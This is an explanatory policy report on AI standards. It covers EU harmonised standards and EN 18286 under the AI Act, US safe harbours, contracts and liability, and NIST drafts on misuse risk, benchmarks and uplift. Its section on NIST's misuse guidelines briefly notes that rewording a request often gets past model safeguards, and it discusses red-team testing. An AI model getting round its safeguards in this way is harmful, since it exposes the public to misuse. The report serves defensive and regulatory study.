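The documents are a modest expense. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006, which is mainly useful to certifiers. If ISO/IEC 42001 and the two guidance documents, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005, cost about the same, a firm could buy all three for just under 500 francs. The guidance documents are optional.

The audits cost more, and weigh more heavily on small firms because audit time grows more slowly than the number of employees. Suppose that a ten-person firm needs five days of auditing and a firm with 1,000 people needs 15, at $1,500 a day. These figures are invented, but they show the effect:

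Small firm: 5 × $1,500 / 10 = $750 per employee

Large firm: 15 × $1,500 / 1,000 = $22.50 per employee

Surveillance and renewal audits add to the cost, as does the time employees spend on assessments and records. Independence rules can raise it further. A firm that needs advice must pay a consultant other than its certifier. The firm also needs an objective internal auditor, who can't be the certifier and is hard to find on staff if all ten employees worked on the same product.

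The standard allows the amount of documentation to vary with an organisation's size and the complexity of its work, so a small firm may need less. The firm can also choose a narrow scope and omit controls it does not need. A certifier can combine the audit with one for information security and do some of the work remotely. A ten-person firm with one low-risk chatbot could also follow the standard without a certificate, and pay for an audit only when an important customer asks for one.

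## What happens when European law relies on standards?

A company that follows the European standard EN 18286:2026 gains a legal advantage under the EU's AI Act because the European Commission, the EU's executive, requested the standard, reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. ISO/IEC 42001 covers much the same subject and became a European standard in March 2026, but it did not go through this process, so following it brings no legal advantage under the Act.

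The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, traces this method to a 1985 policy called the "New Approach". Under that policy, EU product laws contain only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards supply the technical details. Legislators had previously tried to agree on those details themselves, which was slow.

### From a legal requirement to a presumption

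An essential requirement describes the result a product must achieve, or the hazard it must address, but not how to do so. For example, the AI Act treats ranking job applicants as a high-risk use of AI. Article 15 requires software for this use to have an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't give a percentage or name a test, so engineers cannot tell from the law alone whether their software is accurate enough.

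To fill such gaps, the Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. The two bodies may decline. If they accept, their joint committee JTC 21 writes the drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as counsellors and observers but do not help draft the standards.

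After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission assesses whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and an annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. The presumption of conformity begins only once the standard is cited. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls an uncited text "merely a European standard" and notes that citation often comes months or years after publication.

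The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the recruitment company follows a cited standard on accuracy, an authority that doubts the software must show that the software breaks the law. If the company uses its own method, it must show that the method satisfies Article 15. An authority can still win against a company that followed the standard, for example by showing that the software performs badly for older applicants in a way the standard's tests missed. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so following the accuracy standard would not help the company in a dispute about human oversight.

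### The high-risk rules

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Or it can be a safety component of a product covered by the existing laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements for these systems. Article 8 requires providers to consider the system's intended purpose and the state of the art when meeting those requirements. Article 16 lists the provider's duties, and Article 17 requires a quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to ensure compliance. The Commission asked for standards on ten topics, which correspond to the articles as follows.

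| Article | Topic | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submitted for enquiry, May 2026 |
| 10 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development | Not cited |
| 12 | Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted for enquiry, May 2026 |
| 13 | Transparency | Planned for the prEN 18229 series | Not cited |
| 14 | Human oversight | Planned for the prEN 18229 series | Not cited |
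| 15 | Accuracy | Planned for the prEN 18229 series | Not cited |
| 15 | Robustness | Planned for the prEN 18229 series | Not cited |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft in circulation by July 2026 |
| 17 | Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited, October 2026 |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | In development | Not cited |

The list has no entry for technical documentation (Article 11) because the Act itself specifies what the documents must contain. The list also leaves out general-purpose models, for which the Commission relies on a code of practice that gives no presumption of conformity.

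The European Commission wanted more from these standards than NIST offers in the AI RMF. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods of testing, where applicable. It also allows CEN and CENELEC to base their texts on ISO and IEC documents only where these are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with EU values.

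Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but for some companies the alternative is expensive. Most providers of Annex III systems, including the recruitment company, may assess their own systems whether or not they use standards. A provider of a remote face-recognition system may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise, it must submit to an outside assessor, called a notified body. Some product laws listed in Annex I also let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or official substitutes covering all the Act's essential requirements. Until the Commission has cited standards or adopted substitutes for all those requirements, the manufacturer cannot avoid outside assessment this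 way.

### Common specifications as the fallback

The official substitutes for standards are "common specifications", which the Commission adopts itself under Article 41. It can do this only if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is already cited or expected within a reasonable time.

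Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. But a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least as good, while one that does not follow a harmonised standard only has to meet the law's requirements.

CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, so the Commission could argue that the first condition holds. But according to a recital to the Act, the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay before it turns to common specifications (European Union, 2024). That explanation fits these standards fairly well. Common specifications also might not be much faster, because the Commission would probably need many of the experts already busy in JTC 21.

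### How the standards fell behind

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The AI Act was still a proposal, so committees began writing technical details for a law whose wording could change. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the following month CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final law. The new deadline for the standards was 31 August, less than ten weeks later. This seems unrealistic, because CEN and CENELEC had up to two months just to submit an updated work programme, which could leave them about a week to deliver the standards after that. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, confirms that they missed this deadline too.

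At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an exceptional package of measures meant to deliver them by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

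The boards also allowed a draft with a positive enquiry result to skip the second national vote, called the formal vote. Skipping this vote is not unusual when a draft needs no technical changes, but here the committee would leave all comments from the enquiry for the next version. For example, a national body might support a draft on accuracy but point out that one of its tests gives misleading results for small datasets. JTC 21 would normally correct the test before publication. Under the exceptional procedure, it could publish the faulty test and correct it later. Providers could rely on the test in the meantime if the Commission had cited the standard.

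CEN and CENELEC called the measure temporary and said it balanced speed with inclusiveness and consensus. The enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, and the Commission can still refuse to cite a poor standard. But refusing would cause another delay, so the Commission has a reason to be lenient.

### The 2026 amendment

The obligations for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III obligations would have applied.

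Late standards were one of the official reasons for the postponement. The recitals also cite late guidance, late common specifications, and member states that had not set up their national authorities in time. CEN and CENELEC were therefore not solely responsible, and the EU might have postponed the rules even if the standards had been ready.

A postponement was not legally necessary, because essential requirements apply whether or not a standard exists, and a provider can show by other means that it meets them. But without standards, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged the guesses differently. A large company can pay lawyers and testers to deal with that uncertainty, but a small one might have kept its product off the market.

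The delay leaves people affected by high-risk systems, such as a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects in 2027, with fewer protections than legislators originally promised. The effect can also last beyond the new dates, because systems already on the market are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If the recruitment company starts selling its software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to put Annex III systems on the market under this exemption. The exemption may matter less for software that changes often, but it gives providers a reason to avoid significant redesigns, including ones that would improve safety.

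The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If JTC 21 falls behind again, providers will have to comply without a complete set, or the EU will have to change the law once more.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act mandates. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. Secondary sources give different dates for the standard, mostly because the dates refer to different events.

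| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The enquiry on the draft begins |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal approval vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| By 23 July 2026 | The British edition is available |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce that they have published the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

The first date comes from CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) and the second from its *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a later catalogue entry. Since the later entry records a formal vote, EN 18286 apparently did not use the shortcut. The same entry gives a publication date of 4 August but marks the standard as unpublished, so the date was probably a forecast. The adoption date comes from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The Commission cited the standard in October, through Implementing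 Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the European Parliament's researchers mistakenly give that month as its publication date.

A published standard provides no presumption of conformity until it is cited. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July, advertised this presumption almost twelve weeks before the standard could provide it.

Under the draft standard that went to enquiry in October 2025, a provider first decides which AI systems the quality management system will cover and identifies the legal requirements for each. It then writes a strategy for complying with them. For each essential requirement, the provider chooses one or more of four routes: a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard, or a technical solution of its own. For example, a company that makes fall detectors for elderly people might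 use a method it developed after studying the risks of that use.

Further clauses cover the system throughout its life. The provider must verify and validate it, manage its data, control changes and deal with suppliers. After release, the provider must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents, including deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An annex gives guidance on consulting the people whose rights a system could affect.

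The recruitment company must therefore make someone responsible for finding out after the sale whether the software rejects qualified applicants, and for deciding whether a new version needs a fresh assessment. The standard doesn't set how accurate the rankings must be, which is left to Article 15 and to standards that JTC 21 has not finished. A company could therefore follow every clause of EN 18286 and still have no agreed test for its product.

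The Act's wording also leaves open a small legal question, which is whether the presumption of conformity formally covers the duty to have a quality management system. Article 40 ties the presumption for high-risk systems to the essential requirements, but that duty is in Article 17, in the next part of the Act. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption of conformity for both parts, and the Commission has cited the standard, so authorities will probably accept it as evidence of compliance with Article 17, though a court could still have to decide the question.

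### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

JTC 21 could have saved time by offering ISO/IEC 42001 for citation. According to the Commission, that standard helps an organisation set up an AI management system, but its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation start from its own objectives. EN 18286 is for providers, who must each connect their procedures to the specific AI systems they put on the EU market.

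The definitions differ too, because EN 18286 uses the Act's definition of an AI system instead of ISO's.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can add the missing legal duties to its existing procedures, using an annex that matches the draft's clauses to those of the international standard. The 2026 amendment extends a simplified way of meeting Article 17 from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms.

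### The drafts still to come

The other requested standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's researchers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, dated May 2026. The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, went to enquiry the same month. The Slovenian edition of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, is dated 1 July 2026. The cybersecurity enquiry probably also began around May, because Slovenia's edition of the EN 18286 draft appeared two months after the enquiry on that draft began.

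EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same speed, the drafts that entered enquiry in May 2026 would gain legal effect in April or May 2027, about seven months before the Annex III rules apply. The process could be faster if the formal vote is skipped or slower if there are disagreements. The Commission's request is due to expire on 28 February 2027, so it may need an extension or another replacement.

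Seven months is a short time for a provider that has to redesign a product. Companies can prepare using the drafts, but the final versions may differ. The 2026 amendment gives some companies another way to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system counts as meeting them if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

The standards depend on each other, so they are harder to finish separately. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took its definitions of risk, harm and fundamental rights from prEN 18228, which was then only a working draft. The EN 18286 draft also counted damage to property or the environment as harm in its own right, unlike CEN's logging draft of May 2026. Unless JTC 21 aligns the definitions, a provider could have to record an incident under one standard and not the other.

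The amendment also gives the committees more work, because the Commission must now request documents that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. These documents are supposed to build on cited AI standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### Standards in court

Because harmonised standards have legal effects, people have asked the EU's courts to decide what they mean and who may read them.

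The first of two important cases, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*, concerned a Dublin youth centre that James Elliott had built on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water, and the building cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for the stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether it could interpret a text written by a private association. In 2016 the court ruled that it could. The standard was part of EU law because the Commission had initiated and supervised the work and given the result legal effect by publishing its reference.

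If a national court cannot tell what a clause of EN 18286 means, it can ask the Court of Justice, whose interpretation binds courts throughout the EU. A technical committee that uses a vague phrase to settle an argument may be leaving the decision to judges.

The court also held that the presumption for construction products did not bind an Irish court when it decided whether the stone was fit for purpose under sales law. The AI Act is a different law, but similar reasoning could apply to it. An employer whose hiring software proved useless might have a claim against the seller even if the seller had followed every cited standard.

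The second case was about public access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts and standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish transparency group, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which own the copyright and sell copies. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read standards that are part of the law to know their rights and duties.

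The Commission accepts in its 2025 request that the public may also use EU access rules to ask for the AI standards. This is less than free publication, because someone has to apply for access and retailers still sell EN 18286. But it should help a small firm, or a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the software company was supposed to do. The ruling may make ISO and IEC more reluctant to let European committees reuse their texts, since both organizations sell the same material elsewhere.

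The judgment concerned finished standards, and does not by itself reveal who wrote them or why a committee chose one wording over another. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho addressed the drafting stage in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

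## How do voluntary standards come to bind companies in the United States?

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's harmonised standards. A company there usually starts to treat the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as compulsory because a state law, regulator, customer or court gives it a reason to, and the penalty for ignoring the document depends on which of these gave the reason.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

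A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects an organisation from some liability if it follows a named standard or framework. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025, includes one that names NIST's Generative AI Profile. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

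Under the safe harbour, a court cannot find a company liable if the company "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of the profile or with another recognised AI risk framework, which probably includes ISO/IEC 42001. The statute's wording is narrower than the account by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which lists compliance with the profile as a defence in its own right.

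Suppose the invented hospital is in Texas and forgot to tell patients about its chatbot. If an internal review finds the omission, the hospital has a defence as long as it substantially complies with the profile. If a patient points out the omission, the hospital has a defence even if it doesn't follow the profile. If the hospital never discovers the omission, following the profile probably doesn't help.

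It isn't clear what counts as substantial compliance with a document made up of 212 voluntary suggestions. Because the Texas act refers to the "most recent version", NIST can change the legal defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. If NIST replaces the profile with one that has "super intelligence" in its title, a court might have to decide whether the replacement counts as the same document.

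Colorado's AI Act gave standards a larger role (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). It required most companies using high-risk systems, for example to decide who gets a loan, to have a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. A company that found and cured a violation also had a defence if it could prove it was "otherwise in compliance with" both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a suitable alternative.

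Colorado then postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and on 27 April a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The repeal of the 2024 act takes effect on the same day, so the act may formally have been in force for the second half of 2026, although the court order was meant to prevent enforcement while the case continued.

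The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no defence based on NIST or ISO documents. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

| | Texas, 2025 act | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
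|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 30 June 2026, after a postponement | 1 January 2027 |
| Documents named in the defence | Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative | No such defence |
| Must the company cure the violation to use the defence? | Not according to its wording | Yes | No such defence |
| Who enforces the act | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

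### California's disclosure duty

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to disclose how they use standards but doesn't require them to follow any. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a safety framework, which must include how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

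A developer could comply by describing a very limited use of standards. But it must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer writes that it tests every new model using a particular ISO method, it must use that method until it changes its framework. Because these commitments are enforceable, a cautious legal department has a reason to make few of them.

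Draft bipartisan legislation in Congress, released in June, would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. In November 2026, it issued a framework for its examiners to use when evaluating a bank's use of AI. The framework's sixteen components include data governance, testing, outside suppliers and internal audit. The OCC intends the framework mainly for generative AI and AI agents because it has separate guidance on other models.

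Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow, even when the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Banks don't have to set a separate risk appetite for AI, and examiners should use their judgement about a bank's size, complexity and risks.

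This is guidance, and under a rule the OCC adopted in 2021, the agency does not penalise banks merely for departing from guidance. But an examiner can still conclude that a bank's lending model is poorly controlled and that the bank is therefore operating unsafely, which is a matter of law. A bank that expects the examiner to ask who tested the model will want a good answer ready. It will probably ask the company that sold it the model the same question, so the framework can influence software firms that the OCC does not supervise.

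### Government contracts

A government can often require things of its suppliers that it has not required of companies in general. For example, a standard clause in Defense Department contracts, "Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting," requires contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow the security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the information. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misstates its compliance to get paid may owe three times the government's losses.

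The Trump administration used the same method for AI in its 2025 order on "woke AI". The order directed agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not correct the problem, the supplier must pay for removing the model. The principles are not a technical standard, but an agency could make the AI RMF binding in the same way by listing in a contract the outcomes it expects from the supplier.

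Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that procurement can impose a licensing mandate even though the White House's June 2026 order on advanced models disclaimed one. This pressure depends on how much a company wants the government's business, so a developer that hopes to supply several federal departments cannot easily ignore it the way a start-up that sells only to shops can.

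### Private contracts

Private buyers can do the same. The hospital could require its chatbot supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the service, and to give 30 days' notice before changing the model. If the supplier let the certificate lapse, the hospital could claim damages or end the contract, depending on its terms. A patient harmed by the chatbot could not normally enforce the contract, because the patient was not a party to it.

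A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to get such a clause, while a dental practice will probably have to accept the supplier's usual terms. A contract that only requires the supplier to "follow the AI RMF" is of little use, since the supplier can choose which parts to follow. The buyer would do better to name the subcategories, tests and error limits it cares about.

Contracts also determine who pays when a system fails, within limits. Suppose an employer in Colorado buys software to rank job applicants and agrees to pay any damages the developer owes for discrimination. The state's new act will generally void that clause to the extent that it covers the developer's own conduct. The two companies can still require each other to follow standards and can buy insurance.

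### Negligence

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, even if no statute mentions AI. A published standard can serve as evidence of what reasonable care involves. If a hospital patient received a wrong dose because staff had stopped reading a chatbot's drafts, her lawyer could argue that the hospital had failed to monitor the system in use, as the AI RMF calls for. The hospital could use any monitoring records it had kept in its defense.

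Evidence about whether a company followed a voluntary standard seldom decides a case on its own. In the classic decision, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey, and neither had a working radio to receive weather forecasts. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that followed every common AI standard could lose for the same reason if it skipped a cheap and obvious test that the standards did not mention.

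The safe harbours in Texas and Colorado don't apply to these cases. Texas's act gives injured people no right to sue under it, and its defence covers only actions brought by the attorney general. Colorado's 2024 act expressly left other claims unaffected. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects businesses to keep using frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care, even though the replacement act gives them no legal benefit for doing so.

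Following a framework can also create evidence against a company. The hospital's managers wrote down that they would accept six serious errors a week. This was honest, and probably sensible if the alternative was worse, but it would look terrible to a jury. Some companies may therefore prefer not to keep such records, which is bad for safety.

### Are safe harbours worth having?

Safe harbours could reduce that problem. "Reasonable care" gives a small company little idea of what to do, while a named framework gives it a list to work through and some confidence that the effort will count in its favour. Rewarding companies that discover their own violations is also a good idea, since otherwise they may decide not to look. For data breaches, Ohio went further in 2018 by also giving companies a defence against certain private lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised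 framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it may protect companies that document risks without reducing them. Two lenders could each find that their model treats an ethnic group unfairly. One might fix the model, while the other records the finding and explains why it will accept the risk. Because the AI RMF has no pass mark, both could plausibly claim to follow it. A law that shields both from liability would protect the second lender even though it had made no one safer.

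This objection applies more to Texas's law than to Colorado's 2024 act. To use the defence in Colorado, a company had to cure the violation and prove that it followed the frameworks. Texas's defence, read literally, requires only that the company discover the violation in an approved way, although a court might hesitate to protect a company that found a violation and let it continue.

Texas's safe harbour may not change behaviour much either. Most of the act's bans require intent, and few companies will learn from an internal review that they intended to break the law. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company cures the violation and documents the cure in that time. The safe harbour therefore matters mostly for violations that nobody can cure, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. If a company saw a 2% chance of one such violation a year,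 full protection from the maximum penalty would be worth

0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 a year

That is less than the cost of three days of an auditor's time at the $1,500 a day assumed earlier. The sum would be much larger if a court counted each affected customer as a separate violation. The act has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to know whether many companies have adopted the profile because of it.

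As long as the frameworks contain no thresholds, a presumption that the state can rebut, as in the EU, seems better than immunity. The company would still get credit for its work, but the attorney general could win by showing that the system was plainly unsafe. Full immunity would be easier to defend if it depended on a test result.

### A voluntary programme for advanced models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted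 partners, and can help the government choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Unlike the standards described so far, the benchmark is secret. A company can read ISO/IEC 42001 and check its own procedures against it, but it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI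 said this process should not become the "long-term default".

The administration finished its framework for government review of AI models in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework asks only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them for review, and exempts US models that anyone can download. Industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later.

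Critics on both the right and the left call this licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, describes the programme as an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, also calls it a de facto licensing system, and asks which models it covers and who may see the framework.

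A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July. The legal website Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory scheme without a statute, and that the order does not invoke one. This is a good reason to doubt that the order could be enforced on its own. But the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, so the government did not need the order to get a model off the market.

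The government acted against Anthropic seven weeks before the framework was finished, so it cannot have been punishing the company for staying out, which complicates the critics' case a little. Other developers could still conclude that staying out is risky. "De facto licensing" is a fair description for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models are the most likely to be covered, but an exaggeration for the rest of the industry, including companies that release open models. It is also a poor kind of licensing, because the criteria are not public and applicants cannot easily challenge decisions based on them.

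### The September accord

On 29 September, the day Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence", technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord is a pledge that is not based on a standard, so an auditor would have no agreed requirements to check a company against. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might act against a signatory that advertised a promise it was not keeping. Otherwise, a company that broke the accord would mainly risk embarrassment, while one that stayed out of the voluntary testing programme might have to take its best model off the market.

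## Can standards be written for the most capable models and for AI agents?

A product standard for an advanced AI model would need a test that measures what it is supposed to measure and gives roughly the same result when somebody else repeats it. Many AI tests have trouble with both. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST's CAISI write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid.

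For example, a developer may claim that its model is good at mathematical reasoning because it did well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The benchmark only measured how often the model answered those questions correctly, and a model that saw similar problems in training could do that partly from memory. Keller and colleagues also list as open questions how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt, when one AI model can reliably grade another, and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. A committee would need answers to most of these questions to set a pass mark. So far NIST has mostly written about how to test and left the pass marks to others.

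### Deliberate misuse

NIST's draft guidelines AI 800-1 address the deliberate use of general-purpose models to harm the public. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), excludes accidents and covers only "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, including older models.

The draft has seven objectives. Developers should identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they did all this. The work starts before training with "threat profiles", which describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and where in the chain the model would help. This matters because a model may explain a laboratory procedure well and still make little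 difference if the hard part is getting the materials.

The institute recommends starting measurement with quick automated tests. A model that cannot find a flaw in a few lines of code is unlikely to break into real software, so the developer can stop there. A model that finds the flaw is not necessarily dangerous, but the developer then needs slower, more realistic tests. By the same reasoning, the practice task in red-teaming should be at least as easy as the real attack, so that a model that fails the task is unlikely to succeed at the attack.

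This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works less well as models improve. Few leading models now fail the easy tests, so their developers depend on the tests that take more work, where the methods are weakest. The institute acknowledged that realistically imitating an attacker can be dangerous or unethical, and that rewording a request often gets past safeguards. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group that commented on the first draft in 2024, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" wherever it could not yet offer technical guidance. The label would be honest, but it would also give developers an excuse to skip those practices.

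The institute was firmest about model theft. If a developer relies on keeping a model secret and learns that the risk of theft has risen, it should adjust or halt development until it has that risk under control. The wording on dangerous capabilities is softer. It "may be appropriate" to delay development if the available safeguards are not sufficient, and each organisation judges this by its own risk tolerance.

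### Benchmarks

AI 800-2 has a narrower subject, automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the draft into choosing a goal and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff but hopes buyers will benefit too. NIST also warns that benchmarks cannot serve every purpose.

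A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, explains that a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark can differ from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. For example, a model that answers 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly scores 80%, but a buyer usually cares about how it would do on similar questions. If the 200 questions are treated as a sample, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions runs from about 74% to 86%, so a rival model that scored 83% may be no better.

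Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that agents need more than an accuracy score. Two agents could get the same benchmark score by each completing 80% of their tasks. One might always succeed at the same eight tasks out of ten and always fail at the other two, so its owner can do those two by hand. The other might fail at any task one time in five, so its owner has to check everything.

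The choice of tasks can also affect whose problems an evaluation detects. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups support the project and point out that evaluation standards "define what gets measured". A benchmark with no questions about tenants or borrowers will not reveal that a model treats some of them badly.

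### Measuring what a model adds

Whether a model is dangerous often depends on its uplift, or how much it adds to what people can do. NIST's draft on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is dated 24 November 2026. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results.

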